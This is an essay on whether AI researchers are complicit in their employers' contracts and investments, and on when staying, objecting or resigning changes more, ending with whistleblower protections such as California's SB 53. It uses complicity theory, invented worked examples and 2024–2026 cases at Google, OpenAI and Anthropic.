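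A small chance of causing a huge harm also matters morally. Parfit says a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an AI researcher's work raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed eight billion people by one in a hundred million, the expected toll would rise by 80 deaths. By the same calculation, a safety researcher whose work lowered the chance by that much would save 80 lives in expectation, so the calculation helps in judging researchers only if people can tell whether their work raises or lowers the risk.

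In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) puts less weight on effects. No single crew's bombs made much difference to the Dresden firestorm of 1945, but he holds each airman accountable because each intended to take part. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, adds that nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but that one who said "I don't care what happened" would be morally defective. Taking part creates a duty to regret, remember and perhaps make amends. A complicit researcher may therefore have duties like these even when they are not obliged to resign.

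Kutz's everyday examples include helping to design a car that its maker knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system, and owning stock in a company that does business in a country that jails dissidents. AI staff often both build the product and own the stock. But most of them intend only to do tasks such as fixing a training run, not to take part in a wrong. Lawson (2013) would therefore extend Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a different account, in which people can become complicit through a professional role that depends on their organisation's principles. On that account, doing the job conscientiously is no defence if those principles are bad.

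The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees with Kutz. He argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices must make some causal difference, and that they do so by affecting what the main wrongdoer does. On this view, people whose work changed nothing are not accomplices, although Gardner allows that profiting from a wrong afterwards may be a separate wrong. But his view can be stricter than Kutz's, because a person who fails to prevent a wrong can sometimes be an accomplice to it. An executive who could have blocked a contract but kept quiet might be an accomplice even without working on it.

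### How Lepora and Goodin grade complicity

These theories mostly address whether a person is complicit at all. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin also ask how complicit a person is. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which draws on experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, they hold that a person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from committing a wrong jointly, where each person bears full responsibility, and from involvement that could have no effect on the wrong.

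Lepora and Goodin weigh four factors:

- **Badness:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** how far the person is morally responsible for having contributed, which depends largely on what they knew.
- **Contribution:** how much the person's act added, or might add. It counts for more if it is close to the harm, frequent or hard to reverse.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the person adopts the wrongdoer's aim, from eager support to mere compliance.

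*What is complicity?*, a set of notes on the book, gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Under the formula, someone with no responsibility gets no blame. Wanting the wrong to succeed brings some blame, even for a person who contributes almost nothing. Someone who hates the wrongdoer's purpose can still get a good deal of blame for contributing, so private disapproval is not a complete defence.

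Complicity counts against an act but doesn't settle whether the act is wrong overall. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

### Three invented researchers

Ruth's job is to improve a coding assistant. Her employer has sold a 1% non-voting stake to the state fund of a ruler who jails his critics.

Tomas trains a general-purpose model that his employer sells to an army under "all lawful use" terms. The army uses it to compile profiles of peaceful protesters, which no law forbids.

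Ines works on speech recognition. Her company's president gives his own money to a politician whose immigration policy she considers cruel.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. They show how the formula works and do not measure anything.

| | Ruth | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wrong | Jailing critics | Profiling protesters | The immigration policy, if it is wrong |
| Badness | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
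| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Contribution | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 0.00045 | 0.056 | 0.00015 |

Ruth's score is low although the wrong is the worst of the three. The ruler profits only if the shares rise, has other money, and was jailing critics before he bought the shares. The effect of Ruth's own work is the amount by which the fund's profit would have fallen without her, which is probably close to nothing. Parfit rejects the method of dividing the fund's profit among the staff, which he calls the share-of-the-total view. If the fund gained $2 billion and the company had 5,000 employees, that method would give Ruth a share of $400,000. Parfit would still consider what the staff do together, but even their combined work barely affects whether the ruler can afford his prisons. Ruth's contribution would rise sharply if she adapted the coding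 assistant for his police or praised him at his investment conference.

Tomas scores more than a hundred times as high as Ruth, mainly because the army uses the model he helped train. He also knew the terms allowed profiling, and he can't take the model back. If his part in training it were small enough to score 0.001 for contribution, as Ruth does, his blame would fall to 0.00056, only slightly above hers. A defense of Tomas should therefore focus on how much one researcher adds to a model, or how closely training is connected to a particular use. The model's benefits to schools and hospitals affect whether his work is justified overall, but they don't reduce his contribution to the profiling.

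If the work is classified, Tomas may never learn what the army did. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, describes a similar uncertainty. Some members of a firing squad receive blank cartridges, so none knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer approves of the trick when the execution is just, because it spares innocent people from feeling guilty. But if a man believes the victim is innocent and the blank still comforts him, Walzer doubts that he holds the belief seriously. Tomas can't take comfort in secrecy either if he thinks the profiling is wrong and likely to happen.

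Ines's case depends on the first factor. She opposes the politician, but that does not show that supporting him is wrong, and in a democracy people may give money to candidates their colleagues dislike. If the donation supports nothing wrong, badness is zero and she has nothing to be complicit in. If the politician promised to jail his opponents, the badness score would be close to Ruth's. Even then, the president freely chose what to do with his own money, and Ines had no part in the decision. Her position would be worse if the gift served the company's aims, because her work would then support the same project as the donation.

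Tomas also comes first under Kutz's principle, because selling the model to the army is part of the project he joined, while running prisons and electing politicians are not part of the projects Ruth and Ines joined. Gardner's answer depends on whether the model changed what the army did, for example by letting it profile more people, and Tomas may not know that.

### "No one with clean hands could run a business"

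Executives sometimes reply that every company deals with someone objectionable, so anyone who insists on clean hands should stay out of business. Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in his memo on Gulf money. The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, and Walzer made it a subject of modern philosophy, but Walzer's account supports the executives' argument less than they might expect.

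Walzer imagines a good candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer hopes the candidate will make the deal and then believe he is guilty. A politician with dirty hands has done the right thing on balance but has still done wrong. An executive who uses this defence should therefore admit that the deal is wrong, but the remark about clean hands usually serves to dismiss the complaint.

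The argument also doesn't show that a company must accept any particular bad partner, even if no company can avoid all of them. Anthropic, for example, could argue far more easily that it needed SpaceX's chips than that it needed Gulf money.

Walzer gives three reasons why politicians differ from other entrepreneurs: they claim to act for everyone, they rule over others, and they use violence. Frontier developers resemble politicians more closely than most companies do, since OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to work for humanity's benefit and their products may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But nobody elected them, whereas Walzer's candidate owes his duty to win partly to his supporters. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, wants to separate the problem from politics, and Walzer himself accepts that people can dirty their hands in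 private life. A company may therefore use the dirty-hands defence, but it has to show that something important enough depends on the deal.

Walzer also thinks people with dirty hands should be penalized for what they did. He favours a view he finds in Albert Camus, whose assassins accept execution for their killings, because it forces us to imagine a penalty that fits the wrong and so examine the wrong closely. Nobody punishes a company for accepting a lawful investment, but it could penalize itself, for instance by donating as much as a ruler earns from its shares to groups that help his prisoners. If a company calls a deal regrettable but necessary and will accept no penalty for it, outsiders have little reason to believe it regrets the deal.

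None of this obliges a researcher to join a compromised company. Walzer thinks politicians may have no right to keep their hands clean, but that the rest of us probably have a right to avoid "those positions in which we might be forced to do terrible things". He is less patient with a candidate who enters the race and then refuses to do what winning requires. An employee who objects to one contract differs from that candidate, because people who take a job at Google do not promise to help it win every sale.

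### When a commercial motive matters

A company's motive doesn't determine whether its decision is right, though critics often infer that a decision is wrong because the company made it for money. A developer that delays a dangerous model only because its lawyers fear lawsuits has still made the right decision, unlike a sincere idealist who releases the same model. Outsiders can judge a decision without knowing the motive if they can examine its effects and whether the company kept its promises. For example, anyone who reads a contract's clause on autonomous weapons can see whether the clause binds the army.

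When outsiders can't check an evaluator's judgment, the evaluator's motives are evidence of how far to trust it. In a hypothetical example, half of all new models are safe, and a company's evaluator approves 95% of the safe ones. An evaluator with no shares in the company also approves 20% of the unsafe models by mistake, while one whose shares would fall after a rejection approves 60% of them. A model approved by the first evaluator is 83% likely to be safe (0.95 ÷ 1.15), and one approved by the second is only 61% likely to be safe (0.95 ÷ 1.55). If outside testers can repeat the evaluation, they can rely on their own results, and the evaluator's shares matter much less.

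A company's motives also help predict what it will do next. If it protects users' privacy only because privacy attracts customers, it may stop when customers no longer care. Motive also affects how much blame a person deserves. Lepora and Goodin distinguish someone who embraces a wrongful plan from someone who merely goes along with it.

People can use the same test on themselves. Walzer's candidate wonders whether the deal tempts him for the good of the campaign or for his own career. Researchers who defend an employer's new investor could ask whether the argument would seem as good if the investment lowered the value of their own shares. Objectors should face the same scrutiny. Todor Markov's job at Anthropic was a reason to check his accusation against OpenAI, but not to dismiss it.

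### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left a charitable funder to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants its model to have. He took the job even though he sees at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

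He joined anyway. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, despite its part in speeding up the AI race, because a leading developer can study frontier models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good at a crippling cost to its business, so he mostly counts on benefits the company can afford.

Carlsmith argues that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, this would be "not a decisive crux" for him. New employees generally strengthen whatever their organisation already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks the work of safety researchers such as Evan Hubinger does.

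It may be wrong to work for a harmful organisation even when doing so improves the outcome. This question is close to George's problem, and Carlsmith does not try to settle it. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that at least some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. This is weak evidence, because his admiration for their character may influence his verdict on their jobs. His own position is easier to defend than George's, because George would have to advance research he wants abolished, while Carlsmith was hired to make AI safer, which he believes in. But if Anthropic is doing wrong by building superintelligence, he may still contribute to that wrong by making Claude a better product.

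Carlsmith also took precautions against being changed by the job. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he would see losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He listed some of his disagreements with the company so that readers would not take his joining as an endorsement. If he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up". An undated profile by Forethought, a research group, describes him as working on the constitution at Anthropic.

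Much of the discussion on the forum LessWrong was about his equity. One reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's constitution should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that further training is unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that equity had almost no effect on their own decisions, and that friends, status and a stable job were stronger sources of bias. A third person pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent.

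Carlsmith accepted that there was a conflict of interest. He planned to take the equity for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also worried that if every safety researcher refused equity and companies didn't replace it with cash, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. This is a good reason to pay safety staff in cash, but a weaker reason to let the people who judge a model's safety keep a stake in its success.

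Other readers asked about Anthropic's conduct. One asked why views like Carlsmith's did not seem to guide the company's lobbying, and suggested that employees who held them should press its policy team. Another asked what would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race, which Carlsmith had said might one day be necessary. That reader quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but spoke for himself. Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

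Karnofsky's answer is reasonable, but colleagues would struggle to hold anyone to it, because an executive who wants to continue can always predict that a pause would achieve nothing. Carlsmith's condition about his writing is easier to apply, since he will know if Anthropic stops him from publishing. That condition protects his independence, but Anthropic could let him publish freely and still build something he thinks nobody should build.

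## Whether staying or leaving changes more

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought he could do more good inside a frontier developer than outside one. Alex Turner left Google after months of trying to change it from within. Both were judging what effect they could have, which is a separate question from whether they were complicit. A researcher who shares some blame for an employer's contracts may still prevent something worse, and avoiding blame does not guarantee that a researcher changes anything.

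### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what their organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to "change, rather than escape from" the situation, which he called voice (quoted in Belfield). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people try voice first, even when they could easily leave.

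Hirschman saw that each option affects the other. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But the people who care most about an organisation's conduct are often the first to go, leaving nobody to complain. By late October 2026, Turner, René Mayrhofer, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori had all resigned from Google. They were among the most outspoken critics of its Pentagon contract, and they can no longer argue about future contracts from inside the company.

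One argument for staying is that employees can influence their company. OpenAI employees say they helped to move the company towards stronger state AI laws, and an internal review led Google to withdraw from a contest to build drone swarms. Employees who stay may also learn of a plan early enough to stop it, but this advantage is limited, since Google never announced its Pentagon deal internally and Turner learned of it from a group chat. If employees leave, their replacements may have fewer scruples.

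Leaving can badly hurt the employer. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), writing about DeepMind in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that the company was already missing release dates for its next large model. But the employees she interviewed attributed the departures to poaching, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich at companies about to list their shares. Managers who lose people for those reasons will raise pay, but they have no reason to change a contract that researchers object to unless they know it drove people out.

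A resignation is also a more credible warning when the person gives something up by leaving. Jacob Coxon forfeited his Anthropic equity two months before any of it vested, and Turner had no job to go to. Leaving also freed Turner to speak. He had kept his campaign away from reporters while he worked at Google, and afterward he named the executives he thought had failed.

Some employees choose something between staying and leaving. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, kept her job for months by combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October. Few employees could withhold their work this way for long.

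### Replaceability

The argument that a less scrupulous successor would take over depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused.

Mara tests models before release and gets her company to fix ten serious faults a year. If she resigns, her replacement will get six fixed. Her public resignation would also have a 10% chance of bringing in an outside auditor with legal powers, who would get another 20 fixed. Leaving would therefore get 6 + (0.1 × 20) = 8 faults fixed a year on average, compared with 10 if she stays.

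| Change to the example | Faults fixed if she stays | Faults fixed if she leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Stay |
| The replacement gets nine fixed | 10 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Leave |
| The chance of an auditor is 30% | 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Leave |
| Managers ignore half of all reports, whoever writes them | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Neither |

Changing the assumption about the replacement can reverse the answer. If the new person would get more than eight faults fixed, Mara should go. She will struggle to estimate this number because she will probably never meet her replacement, and she has a reason to guess low if she wants to keep her job. The last row concerns her influence. A careful evaluator whom managers ignore gives up little by leaving, even if her replacement is much worse.

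Replaceability works differently for someone whose work does harm. Suppose an engineer's work brings a dangerous release forward by ten days, and a replacement's would bring it forward by nine. Resigning would delay the release by only one day, whereas it would delay it by ten if nobody could replace the engineer. But if skilled people are scarce, the replacement leaves a gap somewhere else, so a resignation may slow the industry more than it slows the employer.

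Employees sometimes defend staying by saying both that someone else would do their work anyway and that they are influencing the company from inside. These claims are in tension because the first implies that the employee is dispensable and the second that they are important. Both can be true of someone whose coding is ordinary but whose opinion the chief executive respects. An employee who makes both claims should be able to say which decisions their opinion has changed.

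### The seat at the table at Google DeepMind

The "seat at the table" argument is that people with ethical concerns do more good by staying where decisions are made. Demis Hassabis, its most prominent defender in AI, started from nearly the opposite position. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. By Kirsch's account, the board met once, informally, in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. Hassabis later tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure under a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

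Hassabis then told his biographer, in remarks Turner quotes, that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through guarantees that would hold whoever was in charge. He decided instead to put his energy "into creating real trust", and wanted to be among those deciding safety issues as they arose. He also doubted that a governance board would be much use, because it "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

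Events at other companies partly support Hassabis's view. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days because most of the staff threatened to leave. A board's formal power has little effect if the people the company needs will not accept its decision. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei himself refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and there is no public sign that the trust that elects most of the company's directors had to press him to do so.

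Turner's rebuttal is mostly about results. Hassabis was involved when Google negotiated its Pentagon contract, but objectors got no binding limits. Turner asks those who say they are staying to steer the company, "What steering?" He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but considers the terms close to the worst he could have imagined.

Turner also thinks an individual is a weaker safeguard than a board. An executive faces the same pressure, but also owns shares, has friends among the other executives and identifies with the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the executive objected. Turner points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had turned down the alternative. This suggests that Hassabis was making the best of a defeat, though he may also have learned from it.

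Kirsch reached the same conclusion independently in his essay "Trust is not Governance". He traced the history of DeepMind's safeguards from the lapsed ethics board, through the abandoned 2018 principles, to the Pentagon contract, which he called the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust.

Hassabis could cite much of the same record for his own side, because the ethics board and the written principles were both forms of governance, and neither lasted. Google could drop both without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's restructuring is a better comparison, because two attorneys general could take the company to court, and it accepted 20 conditions. Kirsch's record is therefore a good argument against any safeguard that a company can cancel by itself, including an executive's seat.

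One contract doesn't show that the seat gave Hassabis no influence over other decisions, and he may have won arguments that nobody has reported. But in August 2026 he moved from chief executive to chairman, and day-to-day control of DeepMind passed to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California and reports to Pichai. Google told Nolan that Hassabis was moving into an expanded role in science and long-term strategy, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Even if that is right, the trust Hassabis built with Pichai was personal, and his successor does not automatically inherit it.

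Hirschman described how, as an organisation does more harm, its members feel more strongly that they must stay to prevent the worst. One way to avoid this trap is to settle in advance which decision by the employer would make them resign, and to tell a colleague. This would also give them more influence while they stay, because an executive who will never leave has little to bargain with.

### Turner's theory of leverage

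Turner's own plan combined speaking up with a threat to leave. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, because a few people who are hard to replace drive its AI work. He first thought he might need ten of those people, then settled on one, Jeff Dean, who he believed could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave.

Several senior employees signalled to Turner that they would back Dean, but Turner designed the plan not to need them, because a company can break up a group with retention offers. In his example, if several people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer just the most senior ones $15 million each to stay. Once a few had accepted, the rest would not know who was still committed, and each would doubt that leaving alone could achieve anything.

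A made-up example shows when he is right. Suppose that a threat by five people works only if all five hold out, and that each has an 80% chance of doing so. The group succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8^5), so a single star with a 60% chance of holding out would be more likely to succeed. But if the threat works when any three of the five hold out, the group succeeds about 94% of the time. These figures assume that each person decides independently. In practice, one person accepting a bonus makes the next more likely to accept, and the bonuses are meant to have this effect.

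A group is therefore stronger than an individual when it can survive a few defections. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023, when most of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The company could not have won over enough of them with retention offers in time. But they had a single demand, safe jobs waiting at Microsoft, and shares that would lose value if OpenAI collapsed. People who object to a profitable contract usually have none of these advantages.

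Nobody has properly tested the theory at Google, since Dean is not known to have threatened to resign before the company signed. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had used large retention and equity bonuses to keep some staff, which Nolan presents as an attempt to slow the departures. If that is right, Google is willing to pay to keep certain people, as the theory requires, but the bonuses don't show whether it would give up a Pentagon contract to keep them.

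### Why most staff have less leverage than in 2018

A scarcity of researchers once seemed to protect a much wider group. "There aren't enough researchers to go around," Hassabis said in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes. Belfield's analysis, published in 2020, now seems to describe an unusually good time for objectors. Developers were short of skilled people, their products needed constant maintenance, and they sold to the public, which could take the objectors' side. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

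Belfield also saw how the advantage could fade. Universities were training more specialists, and companies might move from research to routine implementation, where the skills needed are less rare. Unions were weak, and non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet. He modelled military AI with three players: the government, managers and staff, each of whom had to agree before anything changed.

By 2026 Google's staff had lost the power to block military contracts. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed current and former employees about the reasons. Layoffs had made people more cautious. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven and shares the reporter's surname, said companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought it might replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing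 lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon contract because management had never clearly told them.

Competition further weakened the employees' leverage. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had other suppliers even if Google's employees had won. A refusal by Google could hold up a project in 2018, but by 2026 it would mainly have exposed the company to the treatment that Anthropic received.

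Public attention still helps. OpenAI's Pentagon deal provoked staff dissent and a customer boycott. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and renegotiated parts of it. Nolan reports that Google's deal attracted less attention despite its weaker terms. Timing may partly explain the difference, since OpenAI signed first and drew most of the anger.

The loss of leverage is also uneven. In 2026, companies were still outbidding each other for a few famous researchers while ordinary engineers worried about automation. This fits Turner's view that talent is concentrated at the top, and it means that stopping a contract increasingly depends on whether a few very well-paid people object.

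Employees at DeepMind in London are trying to change this through a union, which would be the first at a frontier developer, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026) reports that members voted by 98% to seek recognition, a figure that covers only people who had already joined, not the whole office. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

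On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who said managers had treated the earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

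Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on December 1 that a vote covering about 1,200 people was coming; Bot Mutiny had put the number at roughly 1,000. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would let an army automate killing without restraint. Employees could then withdraw from one project without leaving the company. A union could also help with the weakness Turner saw in coalitions, because members would learn from a secret ballot how many others agree with them. But UK law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would still have to agree to discuss a right of refusal.

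### What six objections achieved

The table compares six disputes. The last column judges how much of the result would probably have been missing without the staff.

| Dispute | What staff did | Result | Credit to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a petition; several resigned | Google let the contract lapse and banned AI for weapons, then removed the ban in 2025 | High for the contract; the wider ban lasted under seven years |
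| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | Former employees wrote to attorneys general and sought to join a lawsuit | The nonprofit kept much of its control but lost the profit caps | Moderate: they supplied arguments, but officials had the power |
| ChatGPT advertising, 2026 | Zoë Hitzig resigned and published her reasons | OpenAI expanded the ads to 89 countries | None visible |
| The Brockman donations, 2026 | Staff questioned executives; seven funded an opposing group | Greg Brockman said he had no plans to give more | Moderate: he mentioned the distraction to staff, but his second payment was already late |
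| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Hundreds signed letters; Turner drafted other terms; several resigned | Google signed without binding limits | None visible on the terms |
| Anthropic's refusal, 2026 | No public staff campaign against the company | Anthropic kept two limits and lost government business | Unknown: Amodei made the decision, perhaps knowing that staff supported it |

Neither staying to object nor leaving has the better record. The Maven protesters did both, so it is unclear which worked. Current employees had some success with Brockman. Former employees had some with OpenAI's restructuring, where they needed freedom to speak more than access to meetings. Staying and leaving both failed at Google in 2026.

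How much the company stood to lose by giving way explains the results better. Brockman could stop donating without hurting OpenAI's business, and Google could drop Maven without fear of a government blacklist. Advertising, by contrast, was meant to pay for ChatGPT's free users. The main exception is OpenAI's restructuring, where the company gave up something valuable, but it did so under pressure from officials who could sue it. Pi and colleagues likewise list institutions' cost-benefit calculations and alternatives among the factors that shape how disputes over AI end. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that before deciding whether to stay, objectors should consider what the company would lose by giving way.

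### The cases nobody hears about

Public disputes are a biased sample because they leave out objections that worked quietly, including contracts that a manager never pursued because the staff would have hated them. They also leave out people who complained once and gave up, and some who left. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, reports that other staff had left DeepMind or were preparing to leave when Kirsch and Liguori resigned in October. Most of those other staff may never explain why.

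Academic studies have the same bias. Pi and colleagues, for example, searched an incident database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", a method that would miss an engineer privately persuading a director not to make a sale.

The bias could run in either direction. Suppose employees raise 100 objections in private and managers accept 30 of them. Ten of the remaining 70 become public, and two of those succeed. Outsiders see a 20% success rate, but the true rate is 32%. Now suppose managers accept only five in private, and ten of the other 95 become public, again with two successes. Outsiders still see 20%, but the true rate is 7%. Outsiders can't tell from public cases alone which example is closer to reality. A developer could settle the question for its own staff by publishing, each year, how many ethical objections they raised and how many of those changed a decision.

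## How contracts, dismissals and the law treat objectors

In the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, a private company can generally dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason. Statutes forbid dismissal for certain reasons, such as race, union activity and some kinds of whistleblowing. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect objectors at private companies, because it restrains only the government. An objector is therefore protected only if a statute or contract covers the objection, and often none does.

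### Why whistleblower law rarely covers a principled objection

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains that whistleblower protection usually depends on what kind of wrongdoing a person reports and whether they report it through a channel the law recognises. Most existing protections concern breaches of the law. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may endanger the public without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

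Most of the disputed decisions at frontier developers were also legal, as far as anyone has shown. Anthropic can legally sell shares to Qatar's state fund, OpenAI can show advertisements, and Greg Brockman can give his own money to a super PAC. An employee who thinks these decisions are wrong has no offence to report. Under "all lawful use" terms, a Google engineer who objects to the lawful uses has nothing illegal to disclose either, and would probably never find out if the Pentagon used Gemini illegally on a classified network.

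The second condition excludes many of the remaining cases. Jacob Coxon and Mrinank Sharma announced their resignations on X, and social media posts and interviews are not normally protected channels. Private companies build most frontier models, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that protections are generally weaker in private companies than in government.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives staff of listed companies extra protection by forbidding their employers to punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Google's staff have long had this protection, and Anthropic's gained it when the company went public. An Anthropic researcher who believed that the prospectus hid a serious safety problem could report it to the securities regulator under the Act. A colleague who objected to the company taking Abu Dhabi's money could not use the Act, because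 Anthropic publicly announced that investment.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can use contracts to stop former employees from criticising it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that had no end date and barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the share sales it arranged.

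Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. By his account, he expected that refusal to lose him equity worth about $1.7 million, at least 85% of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but as chief executive he was still responsible for them. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their earned equity and released most of them from the promise of silence, so Kokotajlo could keep his shares and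 speak.

OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity is a weak defence of the agreements, because the company would never have needed to impose the penalty if everyone who feared it kept quiet. For the same reason, nobody can count the criticisms that the agreements prevented.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, said the company was removing the clauses, and told people who had signed one that they were free to say so.

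### What became of the "Right to Warn"

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked developers to accept four principles.

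| Request | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreement may ban criticism about risks, and no one may lose earned equity for such criticism | Partly met. OpenAI dropped its threat to equity, and Anthropic has promised not to use such clauses against safety criticism. No law guarantees this for all staff |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met. California requires an anonymous internal channel at the largest developers, but no channel to an independent body |
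| A culture in which staff may criticise openly, provided they protect trade secrets | Uneven. Anthropic researchers have warned publicly about extinction and kept their jobs; OpenAI's October dismissals made some people doubt its culture |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Not met in the United States. EU law gives such people some protection when they reveal breaches of EU law |

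According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI replied at the time that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company had also created a hotline for anonymous concerns.

Developers have the most reason to resist the fourth request, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish confidential material. A company could reduce that risk by naming an outside body to decide whether the process had failed, but it would have to grant the second request first.

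All four requests concern risks from AI, so a developer that accepted them all could still dismiss an employee for publicly opposing an investor, unless the employee could connect the investor to such a risk.

### What the law protects today

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law with whistleblower protections specifically for safety staff at frontier developers. It partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified, because it covers reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. The table compares it with European rules and the main federal proposal.

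| Law | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
| European Union, Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, which include the AI Act since August 2026 |
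| United Kingdom, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety, among others |
| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law protects employees who report such a risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but gives no special protection to those who go to a newspaper.

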